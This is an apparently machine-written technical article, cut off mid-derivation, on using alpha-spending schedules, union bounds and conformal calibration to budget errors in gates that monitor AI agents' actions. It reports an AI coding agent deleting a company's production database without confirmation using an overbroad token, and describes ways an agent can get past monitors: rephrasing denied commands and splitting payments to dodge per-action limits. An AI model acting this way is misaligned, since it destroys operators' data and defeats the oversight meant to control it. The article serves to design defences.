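# Alpha-spending schedules and time-consistent risk measures for monitoring an AI agent's side effects

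## An agent's actions, their side effects and the errors a monitor can make

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can issue refunds, change databases and send emails as well as produce text. Monitoring an agent means judging its actions one by one, preferably before they take effect, and any of those judgments can be wrong. Statisticians met the same problem in clinical trials, where researchers look at accumulating data several times and can reach a wrong conclusion each time. They addressed it with alpha-spending, which divides one permitted probability of error among all the looks. Time-consistent risk measures, which come from mathematical finance, put a number today on losses that may come later. They avoid the contradiction of ranking plan A as riskier than plan B now when A will look no riskier than B in every state that can follow. A simpler alternative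 to these measures is a static reserve, a sum that the operator sets aside before the agent starts and does not revise as information arrives.

An incident from April 2026 illustrates what there is to monitor. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, when it ran into a credential mismatch and deleted the company's production database. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent didn't ask for confirmation first and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

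The hosting company, Railway, published its own account. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that happened to work for everything in the user's Railway account. The agent used it to call a delete command in Railway's programming interface (API), which ran at once and could not be undone. The same deletion through Railway's web dashboard would have waited 48 hours. Farrant reports that the agent also deleted the backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded, so the backups looked unavailable on screen, but Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. PocketOS had its data back two days after the incident, and deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well.

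### Side effects and safe defaults

A side effect is a change that an agent's action makes outside the agent and that the agent cannot undo both freely and immediately. Intended changes count too. For example, a refund that a customer is owed and that the operator told the agent to pay is a side effect, as is a deletion nobody wanted.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) defines side effects formally. It divides the state of the world into a part internal to the agent and an external part, and a contract lists the external components that matter: ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and production systems. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for the next state of at least one listed component, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot reverse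 the change alone within the contract's time and cost limits. Reasoning and text generation fall outside this definition, even if the text is alarming.

Because of the condition about reversal, we can't tell from an action's name alone whether it has a side effect. On the same day and for the same data, the request "Delete this volume" could be undone if made through Railway's dashboard but not if made through its API.

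A gate is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It executes each action the agent proposes, replaces it with a safe default, or escalates it to a person. The safe default is a less committing action fixed in advance. Chen asks that it preserve the intent of the original action while making as few outside commitments as possible. Chen also bars the operator from choosing the default after seeing the action's score. The score measures how much worse the action is than the default, so the operator could otherwise lower the score by choosing a default nearly as bad as the action.

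In practice the default depends on the class of action. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes the Actuarial Action Interface, a gate that prices actions before they run, and sorts them into seven classes:

| Class of action | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | view an order | the action itself |
| Adding data | insert a database row | the action itself |
| Payment up to a fixed cap | issue a coupon | the action itself |
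| Changing data recoverably | update a row | compute the change and record it, without applying it |
| Destroying data | drop a table | log the proposed deletion |
| Payment above the cap | issue a large refund | draft the payment for human approval |
| Binding an outside party | email a customer | pass the request to a human operator |

Other assignments are possible. In *Foundations*, Chen pairs sending an email with saving a draft, a milder default than stopping to fetch a person. Railway's 48-hour hold is also a safe default. The hosting company built it into the tool, so it works even if the customer has no gate.

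Once the default is fixed, the extra loss of an action has a definition:

extra loss = L(a) − L(a⁰)

Here L(a) is the total loss by the end of the run if the agent executes action a and then carries on under a fixed policy, and L(a⁰) is the same total if the gate substitutes the safe default a⁰. Suppose an agent proposes a $300 refund, and the default is a draft that costs $5 of a reviewer's time. If the claim is fraudulent and the reviewer would have caught it, the extra loss is 300 − 5 = $295. If the claim is genuine, the company pays the $300 either way and the extra loss is −$5. (Chen's gate treats a negative price as zero, so an agent cannot earn credit by doing harmless things.)

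Only one of the two branches happens, so nobody observes an extra loss directly. Chen lists three ways to supply the missing branch: run it in a sandbox simulator, compute it from a causal model of the environment, or estimate it from logs of earlier runs. Any guarantee about extra loss is only as reliable as the method the designer used.

For PocketOS, the comparison is easy in outline. A log entry reading "proposed: delete volume" causes almost no loss, so nearly all the loss from the outage counts as extra, along with the labour of reconstruction. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, on rebuilding records from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. The apparent loss also changed over time, since Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, and two days later they were back. A monitor has to estimate losses while such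 events are still unfolding.

### One budget for a hundred checks

Suppose an agent makes 100 gated actions a week, and its operator accepts a 0.05 probability of at least one error over the whole run, here the week. This probability is the error budget, written α. The arithmetic is the same for any kind of error.

If a monitor tests each of an agent's 100 actions in a week at the 5% level, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one error that week is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

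Drug regulators call this the multiplicity problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives figures for trials that measure several independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false finding in the drug's favour. The chance of at least one false finding is about 5% with two outcomes, about 7% with three and about 22% with ten. Few trials have ten primary outcomes, but an agent takes that many actions within a morning.

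The standard correction uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* gives the example of a 10% chance of rain today and a 10% chance tomorrow, which make the chance of rain on at least one of the two days close to 20%. The exact figure is 19% if the days are independent, and it can never exceed 20%. So if the operator allows each of the 100 actions an error probability of 0.05/100 = 0.0005, the probability of at least one error during the week is at most 0.05.

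The bound's main attraction for monitoring agents is that it needs no assumption about how the errors depend on one another. An agent's actions share one model, one set of instructions and often one misunderstanding, so assuming independence would be risky. If the 100 errors were independent, the true weekly probability of at least one error would be 4.9%. If they always occurred together, it would be 0.05%, a hundredth of the budget, and the gate would be far stricter than the operator asked for. An alpha-spending schedule is any rule that divides α into per-step levels α_s, and equal shares are the simplest. Clinical trial statisticians have long used spending functions that divide α unevenly.

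### Shortfalls, false alarms and false clearances

A designer can spend α on at least three different errors, and the formulas look much alike whichever one it is.

The first candidate is a reserve shortfall. A reserve is the amount the operator sets aside for an action, meant to cover its loss with a stated probability, and a shortfall occurs when the loss exceeds the reserve. The reserve is a quantile of the loss, which is the value the loss stays at or below with that probability. For example, an action might have 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 95 cost nothing, four cost $200 and one costs $5,000. Its 99% quantile is $200, because 99 of the 100 outcomes cost $200 or less, so a reserve of $200 falls short one time in a hundred.

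This is the error that Chen budgets for in *Insuring Every Action*. Chen requires that, given everything known before action s, the extra loss stay within the action's reserve c_s with probability at least 1 − α_s, and that the levels α_s add up to no more than α. By the union bound, the probability of any shortfall during the run is then at most α. If no action's extra loss exceeds its reserve, the running total of extra losses cannot exceed the running total of reserves, so with probability at least 1 − α the reserves cover the losses throughout the run. The argument concerns the accuracy of a forecast and does not classify actions as good or bad.

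False alarms and false clearances are classification errors. A false alarm stops or flags an agent whose behaviour is acceptable, and a false clearance approves an unsafe action, agent or update. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a widely used gate. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews the riskier actions before they run. In testing, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The second sample is small because a case is included only when an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody catches and labels it. The 95% interval for the 17% figure therefore runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

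At those rates, if all 100 of the week's actions in the running example are acceptable and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%. That is far over a budget of 0.05, but it hardly matters, because a wrongly blocked action leads to one retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. If one of the 100 actions is dangerous, it gets through with probability 17%. If five are dangerous, at least one gets through with probability 61%. An operator who put great effort into lowering the 33% to 5% would have reduced the less harmful of the two errors.

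Lowering one of the two rates also tends to raise the other. Auto mode has a quick first filter that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the review cuts the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. Anthropic chose that trade-off deliberately, for a product where constant interruptions drive people to switch the checks off. The opposite trade-off might be right for a check on calls to a payments system.

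A limit on false alarms does not limit missed harm, because the false-alarm rate is measured only on acceptable actions. Suppose the agent proposes an unacceptable action, deleting a production database, and two gates each have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The first gate blocks 5% of all actions at random, so it lets the deletion through with probability 95%. The second inspects the command and blocks the deletion with probability 99%.

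People who borrow α from medicine can miss this, because in a trial α already limits the dangerous mistake. A trial starts from the null hypothesis that the drug has no effect. Rejecting it means concluding that the drug works, and α limits the probability of doing so when the drug has no effect. This protects patients from useless drugs, and the FDA says that its concern is to minimise false favourable conclusions. The FDA also warns that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, since the trial may have been too small. The same warning applies directly to monitoring an agent.

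A monitor's designer has to choose the null hypothesis, and that choice determines which error α limits. If the hypothesis is "this action is acceptable", rejecting it raises an alarm, and α limits false alarms. A quiet monitor then proves little, because it would also stay quiet if the action were dangerous but the evidence were too weak to show it. If the hypothesis is "this action is unsafe", the gate approves the action only when the evidence is strong enough to reject the hypothesis, and α limits false clearances. This is closer to drug approval, where the burden of proof is on whoever wants to proceed. But at a level of 0.0005 per action, many harmless actions will never gather enough evidence in their favour, and the gate will turn them into drafts and log entries instead of carrying them out.

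The designer must choose the hypothesis before seeing the data. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the international body that harmonises drug rules, covers trials that are modified in response to interim results. Analysing such trials with conventional methods usually raises the false-positive probability, and can more than double it when researchers adjust the sample size to the effect seen so far. To control that probability, researchers must specify in advance the criteria for stopping early for efficacy. Similarly, an operator who decides what counts as an alarm only after reading the agent's log cannot keep the probability of a false alarm within a set error budget.

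Escalating an action to a person does not remove the risk of error, because the person may approve something dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking a human by default therefore has its own false-clearance rate, which rises the more often the gate asks. Auto mode's 11% miss rate in this test is lower than the 17% miss rate reported earlier, perhaps partly because the planted commands posed a less subtle question. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had recognised the danger but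 misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

### Actions, episodes and updates

The number 100 in the running example is a choice as well. It counts actions. If five actions on average make up one customer conversation, the same week holds 20 episodes, and an equal split gives each a level of 0.0025 where an action would get 0.0005. If the operator tests only new versions of the model before they replace the old one, and a new version arrives once a week, there is a single test and it gets the whole 0.05. (A monitor can also pool the evidence from all the actions into one running score, an e-process, which the operator may check at any time.)

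Larger units make the statistics easier because there are fewer tests and more evidence for each, but the results come later. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a review at the end of the episode would have come too late to prevent the loss. For anything irreversible, the unit has to be the action, and the monitor has to check it before the agent carries it out. Episodes and updates suit slower questions, such as whether the agent's refunds have been drifting upwards since the last version.

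Error rates quoted for different units are easy to confuse. Anthropic mentions that at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions include a denial by the gate. That sounds a good deal worse than 0.4% of calls. But if a gate denies 0.4% of calls independently, a session of 26 reviewed calls will contain at least one denial with probability 10%. (Gusto's denials presumably include correct ones, so the match is only arithmetical.)

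Even when the action is the unit, someone has to define where one action ends. An agent can split a refund into five smaller refunds, and if each counts separately, they get five shares of the budget. Worse, in Chen's scheme each might fall under the cap below which payments use none of the budget. Chen therefore has the gate map economically equivalent proposals to the same exposure, so that the five refunds draw on one budget. Anthropic applies a similar rule to code, counting a chain of commands as one action.

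Auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row, so an agent that keeps rephrasing a dangerous command gets three attempts. If the gate misses 17% of dangerous commands and its errors on the three versions are independent, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 43%. The errors are probably not independent, since a gate that blocks a deletion once is likely to block it again. But a designer who counts the three attempts as one test assumes the favourable case, in which the gate makes the same decision every time.

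The risk of error grows with the length of the run. If a monitor has an error budget of 0.05 that renews every week, and it uses each week's budget in full, the chance of at least one error over 52 independent weeks is 93%. Spreading 0.05 evenly over the year's 5,200 actions instead leaves each action with a level of about 0.00001, and few forecasts of an agent's losses are reliable that far into the tail.

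### A probability and an amount

The error budget α is a probability, and the loss budget B is the total amount of money the operator is willing to lose over the run. Each budget constrains the other through the reserves.

A small α uses up B quickly. The earlier action has 95 free outcomes, four at $200 and one at $5,000. If the agent proposes it 100 times in the week, the expected loss is $58 per action, or $5,800 in all. With α = 0.05 split equally, each reserve must cover the loss with probability 99.95%. That quantile is $5,000, so reserves for the full week come to $500,000. If B is $10,000 and the gate deducts each reserve as it goes, it will execute two actions and send the other 98 to their safe defaults. If the operator used the 99% quantile instead, each reserve would be $200 and the same B would cover 50 actions, but the probability of at least one shortfall over a full week of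 100 would be 63%.

α also places no limit on the size of a loss that exceeds the reserve. Suppose the rare outcome costs $50,000 instead of $5,000. The 99% quantile is still $200, and a $200 reserve falls short as often as before. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, does rise. The worst 5% of the original action's outcomes consist of four losses of $200 and one of $5,000, which average $1,160. With the $50,000 loss, the average is $10,160. A designer who limits only the frequency of shortfalls, at α = 0.05, accepts that the loss can be of any size in up to one week in twenty.

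## Setting the alpha-spending schedule

Dividing the error budget into equal shares works only if the operator knows the number of actions in advance. Clinical trials had the same problem, because the boards that review trial data do not always meet when, or as often as, the statisticians planned.

### From planned looks to spending functions

When statisticians look at a trial's accumulating data, they compute a z-score, which is the difference between the treatment groups divided by its standard error. They declare the drug effective if the z-score exceeds a threshold. For a single look, a threshold of 1.64 gives a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. Keeping the overall chance at 5% across several looks requires higher thresholds. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time, which is 2.12 for five equally spaced looks. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas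 Fleming proposed thresholds that start high and fall, which for the same five looks are 3.92, 2.77, 2.26, 1.96 and 1.75.

According to FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), O'Brien and Fleming's approach tends to require very persuasive results to stop a trial early, while Pocock's makes early stopping more likely. Both require researchers to plan the number of looks and the amount of data at each one.

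The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial exposed the problem with that requirement. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes how the trial assigned 3,837 patients to the drug propranolol or a placebo and used O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds for seven planned looks. It stopped almost a year early, after the sixth look gave a score of 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23. Critics then noted that the monitoring board had met on calendar dates rather than after equal numbers of deaths. Statisticians also wondered what threshold would have applied if the board had decided to meet again a month later.

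Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved this by fixing only the rate at which a trial spends α. Their method measures progress by the information fraction t, the share of the trial's planned information collected so far. In a comparison of averages, t is the number of patients observed divided by the target number. In a survival trial, it is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. A spending function α(t) gives the total α spent by the time the trial reaches t, rising from 0 at the start to α at t = 1. If researchers look at the data at t₁ and next at t₂, the second look can spend α(t₂) − α(t₁). They must choose the function before they see data, but they don't have to set the number or dates of the looks in advance.

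Two of Lan and DeMets's functions imitate the older designs:

Pocock-type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming-type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The variable exceeds z_{α/2} with probability α/2, so z_{α/2} is 1.96 when α = 0.05. The second formula is the probability that a continuous random walk (Brownian motion) crosses a fixed line at height z_{α/2} by time t. Lan and DeMets chose the first formula because it is simple and gives thresholds close to Pocock's.

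| Cumulative spending, α = 0.05 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock-type | 0.0179 | 0.0310 | 0.0414 | 0.05 |
| Uniform, αt | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien-Fleming-type | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0236 | 0.05 |

Pocock-type spending uses 62% of the budget by the halfway point, while O'Brien-Fleming-type spending leaves more than half of the budget for the last quarter.

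### Why trials can do better than the union bound

To spend 0.01 at the first look, statisticians use a threshold of 2.33, which the z-score of a useless drug exceeds 1% of the time. To spend another 0.01 at the second look, they need a different threshold, one that a useless drug has a 1% chance of crossing at that look without having crossed the first threshold earlier. Calculating it requires the joint distribution of the two z-scores.

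In a trial, that distribution is known approximately. Each look uses all the data from earlier looks plus some new data, so the scores are approximately jointly normal, and the correlation between two of them is the square root of the ratio of the amounts of information. For one look at half the data and another at all of it, the correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Numerical integration then gives the thresholds one after another. With uniform spending over five looks, Lan and DeMets obtained 2.33, 2.22, 2.12, 2.03 and 1.96. A useless drug's score exceeds 1.96 at the fifth look 2.5% of the time, but in three-fifths of those cases the trial has already stopped, so the fifth look adds only 0.01 to the error probability. The union bound doesn't account for this overlap, so it would keep all five thresholds at 2.33.

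The difference grows with the number of looks. In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, the streaming company Spotify compared several methods by simulation. With 14 looks, a test based on a spending function detected a modest real effect 90% of the time, while an equal split under the union bound detected it 75% of the time. With 56 looks, the figures were 89% and 62%. With 500 looks, the equal split fell to 40%, and Spotify did not run the spending-function test because the integration it requires becomes impractical beyond a few hundred looks.

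An agent's monitor usually has no such joint distribution. One action might be a refund and the next an email to a supplier, each with its own loss, and no single score accumulates across them. Nobody knows how strongly the errors depend on one another, and the dependence can change when the developer updates the model. So the designer falls back on the union bound. This costs less than Spotify's figures suggest, because separate actions need not overlap in the way that repeated looks at the same data do. For independent errors the bound is almost exact. (Where a monitor does accumulate one score, such as the average refund in weekly batches, the clinical method can apply.)

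The union bound also holds however the agent times its actions. The FDA warns that a trial's false-positive probability can rise if researchers use the results so far to choose when to look next, for instance by looking sooner because the last score was close to the threshold. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that someone trying hard to abuse a spending function can double the error probability, though the common functions are difficult to exploit. An agent chooses when to act in response to everything that has happened, and setting a schedule of looks in advance cannot prevent that. The bound on the whole run still holds because each α_s limits the error probability given everything known just before the action.

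### What stands in for time

Unlike a clinical trial, an agent's run has no target number of patients, so the designer has to decide what t measures. The obvious choice is the number of actions so far divided by the number expected. This is reasonable only if the actions are roughly similar, because it counts a $20 coupon and a $2,000 refund equally.

Another choice is exposure, the money put at stake so far divided by the total planned for the run. This is closer to what survival trials do when they count deaths instead of patients. If the week's planned exposure is $20,000 and spending is uniform, a $300 refund gets a level of 0.05 × 300/20,000 = 0.00075, and a $20 coupon gets 0.00005. Splitting the refund into five parts gives the agent no advantage, because the five levels add up to the same 0.00075. Actions such as deletions have no set dollar value, so someone has to assign one in advance.

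Calendar time is easy to measure but produces odd levels for single actions. Suppose the week's budget accrues evenly and each action may use whatever has accrued since the previous one. An action nine seconds after the previous one gets a level of about 0.0000007, while the first action after eight idle hours gets 0.0024, or 3,200 times as much. This restrains an agent that suddenly starts acting very fast, but otherwise the length of the pause has little to do with the risk. Calendar time is better suited to scheduled reviews, such as a weekly test for drift in the size of refunds.

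All three choices require an estimate of the total, and the estimate can be wrong. If it is too low, the run continues past the planned total. In Spotify's simulations, tests that did this had a false-positive rate of 7% to 8% instead of 5%. A gate can avoid this by sending every further action to its safe default once t reaches 1, though the agent then stops being useful. If the estimate is too high, part of the budget goes unspent, so a schedule that saves most of its budget for the end is a poor choice for a run that may end early. When Spotify planned for 750 users per group and got 500, the detection rate fell from 90% to 83% under a schedule proportional to t², and from 93% to 72% under one proportional to t³, which saves more of its budget for the end.

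### What a small level costs

An action's reserve is the loss it exceeds with probability α_s. How fast the reserve grows as α_s shrinks depends on how quickly large losses become rare. For example, if the loss is exponential with mean 1, the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), so the reserve is ln(1/α_s). If the loss is Pareto with tail index 2 and minimum 1, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x², so the reserve is 1/√α_s.

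| Equal shares of α = 0.05 | Level α_s | Exponential reserve | Pareto reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 5.3 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 7.6 | 44.7 |
| 5,200 | 0.0000096 | 11.6 | 322 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of actions adds 2.3 to the exponential reserve and multiplies the Pareto reserve by 3.2. At 100 actions, the exponential reserve is 7.6 times the average exponential loss, and the Pareto reserve is about 22 times the average Pareto loss of 2.

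These sums are large even when the tail is light. For 100 exponential losses, the reserves total 760. Covering the week's total loss with 95% probability would take 117 if the losses were independent and 300 if they were always equal. The gate holds more because it must cover every action's loss individually.

An operator who can accept one shortfall a week may relax that promise. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, observe that if a false conclusion in an online experiment requires errors at r separate looks, the designer can multiply each look's level by r. This works because the probability of at least r errors is at most the sum of the levels divided by r. For an agent, a budget of 0.05 for two or more shortfalls allows a level of 0.001 per action, which lowers the exponential reserve to 6.9 and the Pareto reserve to 31.6. The one permitted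 shortfall can be of any size, so this approach suits refunds but not deletions.

A small level is much easier to meet when the monitor tests an average, because it can collect more data. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, considers agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools, and tests each proposal on fresh examples before adopting it. The level for the j-th test is proportional to 1/j², so the 100th test gets a ten-thousandth of the first test's level. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/level. With two metrics scored from 0 to 1, α = 0.05 and a true effect 0.2 above the pass mark, Lonkar's formula requires about 3,900 evaluation examples per metric at the first test and about 11,300 at the hundredth, which is less than three times as many. (If the designer divides the margin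 equally between the two sources of uncertainty, the formula also requires four times as many examples to check the automatic evaluator against a more trusted one.) A gate deciding on one deletion cannot use this method, because it cannot repeat the deletion thousands of times and average the results.

### Uniform, front-loaded and back-loaded schedules

Under the union bound, every division of the same α gives the same guarantee. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that an equal split does slightly better under a stronger assumption, that each step s has an error probability of at most α_s given that no earlier step had an error. The probability of an error-free run is then at least the product of the terms 1 − α_s, which is largest when the levels are equal. For 100 steps and α = 0.05, the product is 95.12%, compared with 95% under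 the union bound, so the gain is tiny. The choice of how to divide α therefore has to be based on what the different levels do in practice.

A larger α_s can loosen or tighten control of the agent, depending on which error α limits. In a gate where α limits reserve shortfalls, a larger α_s means a smaller reserve, so the gate executes more actions. If α limits false clearances, the gate also executes more actions, because it approves them on weaker evidence. But in a monitor where α limits false alarms, a larger α_s lowers the evidence needed to stop the agent. Front-loading α therefore makes a gate more permissive and an alarm more sensitive at the start of a run.

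For a newly deployed agent, then, it makes sense to spend most of the gate's budget late and most of the alarm's early. Trial monitors liked O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds for a similar reason, since early patients may not resemble later ones and the first results rest on few events. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, also described by DeMets and Lan, supports making the alarm sensitive early. Its drugs proved unexpectedly harmful, and the trial stopped with less than 10% of the expected events. Its spending function resembled the O'Brien-Fleming type but was less strict early on. The standard version would have spent less than one part in a billion by then.

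The O'Brien-Fleming-type function must be modified before it can be used for a gate. Over 100 actions, it gives the first action a level of about 10⁻⁸⁵. At that level, the exponential reserve would be 195 times the average loss, and the Pareto reserve would have 43 digits. Lan and DeMets noticed a mild form of this problem in trials and suggested capping the threshold, for example at 3.5. The equivalent for an agent is a minimum level. If the designer divides half of α equally among the 100 actions and back-loads the other half, every level is at least 0.00025, and the reserve is at most 8.3 in the exponential case and 63 in the Pareto case.

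Front-loading a gate suits a run whose risky work comes first, such as a database migration followed by routine checks. An operator can use the Pocock-type function directly because its levels fall gradually, from 0.00085 to 0.00032 over 100 actions, while the Pareto reserve rises from 34 to 56. Uniform spending is a sensible default when the number of actions is known and their risks are similar. Chen uses it in the main experiments with the Actuarial Action Interface and names front-loading and back-loading as options for the operator, but does not compare the three. The argument for using either alternative with agents is still based on arithmetic and the analogy with trials.

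Past runs can help to set the overall scale. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) finds that a fixed schedule can be too strict in practice. It multiplies every share by a common factor, the largest for which labelled logs of earlier runs still support the error guarantee. The guarantee there limits the expected proportion of wrong acceptances, which is weaker than limiting the chance of any error at all. (Schedules that respond to results during the run need further rules.)

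### Runs with no known end

Many agents have no planned last action. The level then cannot be constant, because any positive number added up often enough exceeds α. The levels must shrink towards zero fast enough that their infinite sum is at most α.

A convenient choice is α_k = α/((k+1)(k+2)), where k is the number of earlier actions, which gives α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on. Each term equals α/(k+1) − α/(k+2), so neighboring terms partly cancel when added, and the sum approaches α. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same series, numbered from 1, for AI systems that adopt changes to themselves only after a statistical test. Lonkar uses the closely related series of inverse squares. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) also uses inverse squares if the number of attempts is unlimited, but splits the budget equally if the designer can cap that number.

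Geometric schedules spend a fixed fraction of whatever budget remains. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version that spends half each time. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) discusses the same halving rule for repeated certification of AI deployments and concludes that it gives the strongest guarantee but starves the deployment. The size of its later reserves supports that verdict:

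| Schedule, α = 0.05 | Level, 1st action | Level, 100th action | Exponential reserve, 100th action | Pareto reserve, 100th action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, run of 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 7.6 | 45 |
| Half of the remaining budget | 0.025 | 4 × 10⁻³² | 72 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1% of the remaining budget | 0.0005 | 0.00018 | 8.6 | 74 |
| Inverse squares, 6α/(π²(k+1)²) | 0.030 | 0.0000030 | 12.7 | 574 |
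| α/((k+1)(k+2)) | 0.025 | 0.0000050 | 12.2 | 449 |
| 100α/((k+100)(k+101)) | 0.0005 | 0.00013 | 9.0 | 89 |

The last row applies an idea from Bax and colleagues, who drop the first terms of a series and rescale the rest so that the budget is not used up at the beginning. Here the series starts at its hundredth term, which gives the first action almost the same level as under equal shares, leaves half of α after 100 actions, and lets the run continue forever. Spending 1% of the remainder looks slightly better at the hundredth action, but by the thousandth its Pareto reserve is about 6,800, against about 490 for the shifted series. The shifted series is the better of the two for an agent that has no planned end and will probably take hundreds or thousands of actions.

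*Conformance as a Distribution* notes that restarting the schedule for each new episode removes any limit on the probability of error across episodes. Lonkar therefore numbers all tests in one sequence that does not restart after a rejection or a rollback. An operator with several agents can divide α among them in any proportions and run a separate schedule for each.

The designer must also decide which steps use up a share. When a monitor tests updates, even a failed test uses one, because it could have approved a bad update. When a gate budgets for shortfalls, an action sent to its safe default has no extra loss and cannot cause a shortfall, so the next action can use its share. This holds only if the reserves are adequate for the actions the gate executes. A gate that recomputes a noisy estimate until it gets a low one will execute the actions whose risk it has underestimated. To prevent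 this, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* uses a share for every attempt, including those it discards.

### Irreversible actions

Minimizing the total reserve can put most of the risk of error on the largest actions. Suppose 90 of the week's actions have exponential losses with a mean of $10, and the other ten have a mean of $500. Equal levels of 0.0005 require a total reserve of about $44,800. Making each level proportional to the mean loss gives the smallest total, about $35,800. But this raises each large action's level to 0.0042, so the limit on the probability of a shortfall among the ten rises from 0.5% to 4.2%. The union bound still holds because a shortfall on a coupon and a shortfall on a deleted database each count as one error.

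For irreversible actions, the operator will usually want to allocate less than an equal share of alpha. With a heavy tail, this quickly becomes impractical. Cutting the level from 0.0005 to 0.00005 raises the Pareto reserve from 45 to 141, and estimating a quantile that far out takes more data than most operators have.

It is often easier to limit the loss itself. For example, the $300 refund, whose safe default is a draft, has an extra loss of at most $295. If the gate reserves the full $295, a shortfall is impossible and the action needs no share of α. Fully reserving for 80 small, capped actions leaves all of α for the other 20. Each one's level rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025, and its Pareto reserve falls from 45 to 20. For databases, tested backups can make the worst outcomes less severe, and a delay before deletion can give someone time to cancel.

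Rolling back the agent does not have this effect, because, as Lonkar points out, restoring an earlier configuration does not undo what the agent has already done to external systems. If an action is irreversible and nobody can bound its loss, no schedule can give it a reserve that is both reliable and small enough to set aside, so the gate should use the safe default.

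## Calibrating the limit for each action

If an action's losses follow a known exponential or Pareto distribution, finding the reserve for its level α_s takes one line of algebra. Operators rarely know the distribution, but they usually have a log of past actions and the resulting losses. Split conformal prediction turns this log into a limit that meets the level, whatever the shape of the distribution.

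### From past losses to a limit

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the method for predictions in general. For a reserve, it works as follows:

1. Split the past cases in two, and use the first part to build a model that predicts an action's extra loss.
2. For each of the n cases in the second part (the calibration cases), subtract the predicted loss from the actual one. The difference is the case's score.
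3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α_s)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that score to the prediction for the new action. The sum is the reserve.

Chen's gate also adds a calibration term to a point estimate of the extra loss. With 99 calibration cases and a level of 0.05, the calibration term is the 95th smallest score, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that score is $110 and the model predicts a loss of $40 for the next refund, the reserve is $40 + $110 = $150.

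The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, as in a shuffled deck. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the 99 old scores. It exceeds the 95th old score only if it takes one of the top five ranks, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even if the prediction model is poor, though a poor model produces larger reserves. Errors in the calibration losses do matter, and each "actual" extra loss includes an estimate of the loss the safe default would have caused.

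The same steps can set the threshold for an alarm. The scores are then suspicion ratings of acceptable past actions, and α_s limits false alarms. To limit false clearances, the operator needs ratings of actions known to be unsafe, and such actions are scarce. Anthropic's test of auto mode had 52 real overeager actions, so the smallest false-clearance level it could support is 1/53, or about 1.9%.

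### How many cases a small level needs

The position in step 3 cannot be greater than n, because the list has only n scores. So (1 − α_s)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α_s − 1

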